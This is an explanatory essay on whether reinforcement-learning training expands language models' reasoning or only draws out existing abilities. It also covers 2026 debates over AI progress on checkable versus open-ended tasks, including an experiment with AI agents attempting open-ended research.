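The base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve. It also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of it. By contrast, fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k for every k, presumably because the stronger model supplied methods that the small one lacked.

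Loss of variety was part of the cause. But when the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind at large k. Adding a KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and with each one, the trained model scored more than 40 points lower on its first attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts. Even if the base model sets the limit for training, these methods fell far short of it, so training still has much room to help.

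Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes, because a model that gets hundreds of tries at a problem may eventually hit on a short numerical answer. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model for up to 1,024 attempts.

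Rewarding correct answers can also improve reasoning that nobody checks. For example, if half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half use unsound reasoning, which does so 10% of the time, then a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so attempts with sound reasoning have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.8, and those with unsound reasoning have −0.8. Training makes sound reasoning more common as long as it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

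The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the model learns to reason in a new way. If a model never reasons soundly about a problem, the update has no sound reasoning to reinforce. The experimental result is stronger evidence against the elicitation view, though it depends on an AI judge with only 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand.

Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On a harder contest, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck wasn't the main reason the base models caught up. Base models also caught up on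 programming problems, which are very hard to solve by guessing.

Other experiments gave contrary results. Wen and colleagues cite one in which a trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems at up to 1,024 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a group of studies that used artificial puzzles to separate basic skills from combinations of them. Pass@k rose substantially after training in these studies, which suggests that the models had learned to combine skills in new ways. The dispute was still going in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared.

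A curriculum, which usually orders problems from easy to hard, could plausibly make a difference. If a policy writes eight answers per problem and solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 0.08% chance of producing a correct answer and will almost never learn from that problem. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to one in a hundred, the chance rises to 7.7%, and it can learn from the hard problem. Short training on a fixed set of problems would miss this effect. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and relatively little training, and left open whether much more training would let the trained models overtake the base models.

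The evidence therefore supports the view that much of the open training of early 2025 drew out abilities the models already had. It is only weak evidence that such training can never go beyond those abilities.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks in 2026

If automatic checks removed the limit only where they apply, progress should have become uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see such uneven progress, with rapid gains on tasks whose results are easy to verify and "a growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. They are asking whether AI can automate AI research, which involves both kinds.

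Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

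The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. In a second test, on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

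The agents also used AI to review their drafts. Over dozens of revisions, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Here the agents had a usable judgment of quality but lacked the ability to act on it. A better reward might help future models learn to do so, but each attempt takes days, so they would have far fewer attempts to learn from than they do with mathematics problems.

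Two research questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. More importantly, one experiment at one time can show a gap but not that the gap is growing.

The writer Benjamin Todd argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) that the conclusion many people draw from such gaps confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only about two years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. AI models' ratings of philosophical arguments have come steadily closer to experts', and on the current trend would match them in the first half of 2028. The best models have also kept doing better in people's votes on creative writing.

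Todd gives two reasons to expect this to continue. First, tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones but take longer. Second, skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

His examples are good evidence against a standstill but weaker evidence of rapid progress, because every benchmark needs a way to score answers, which favors the parts of a field that are easier to check. Votes on creative writing also have the biases of other public rankings. None of the examples separates the effect of preference training from that of better base models or of reasoning skills learned elsewhere, so they can't show that RLHF itself has avoided diminishing returns.

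Open-ended skills can improve quickly while checkable ones improve faster, so Kapoor and colleagues could be right about the gap and Todd about the speed. They disagree mainly about how much the remaining gap will hold back AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would show whether the agents have begun to catch up.
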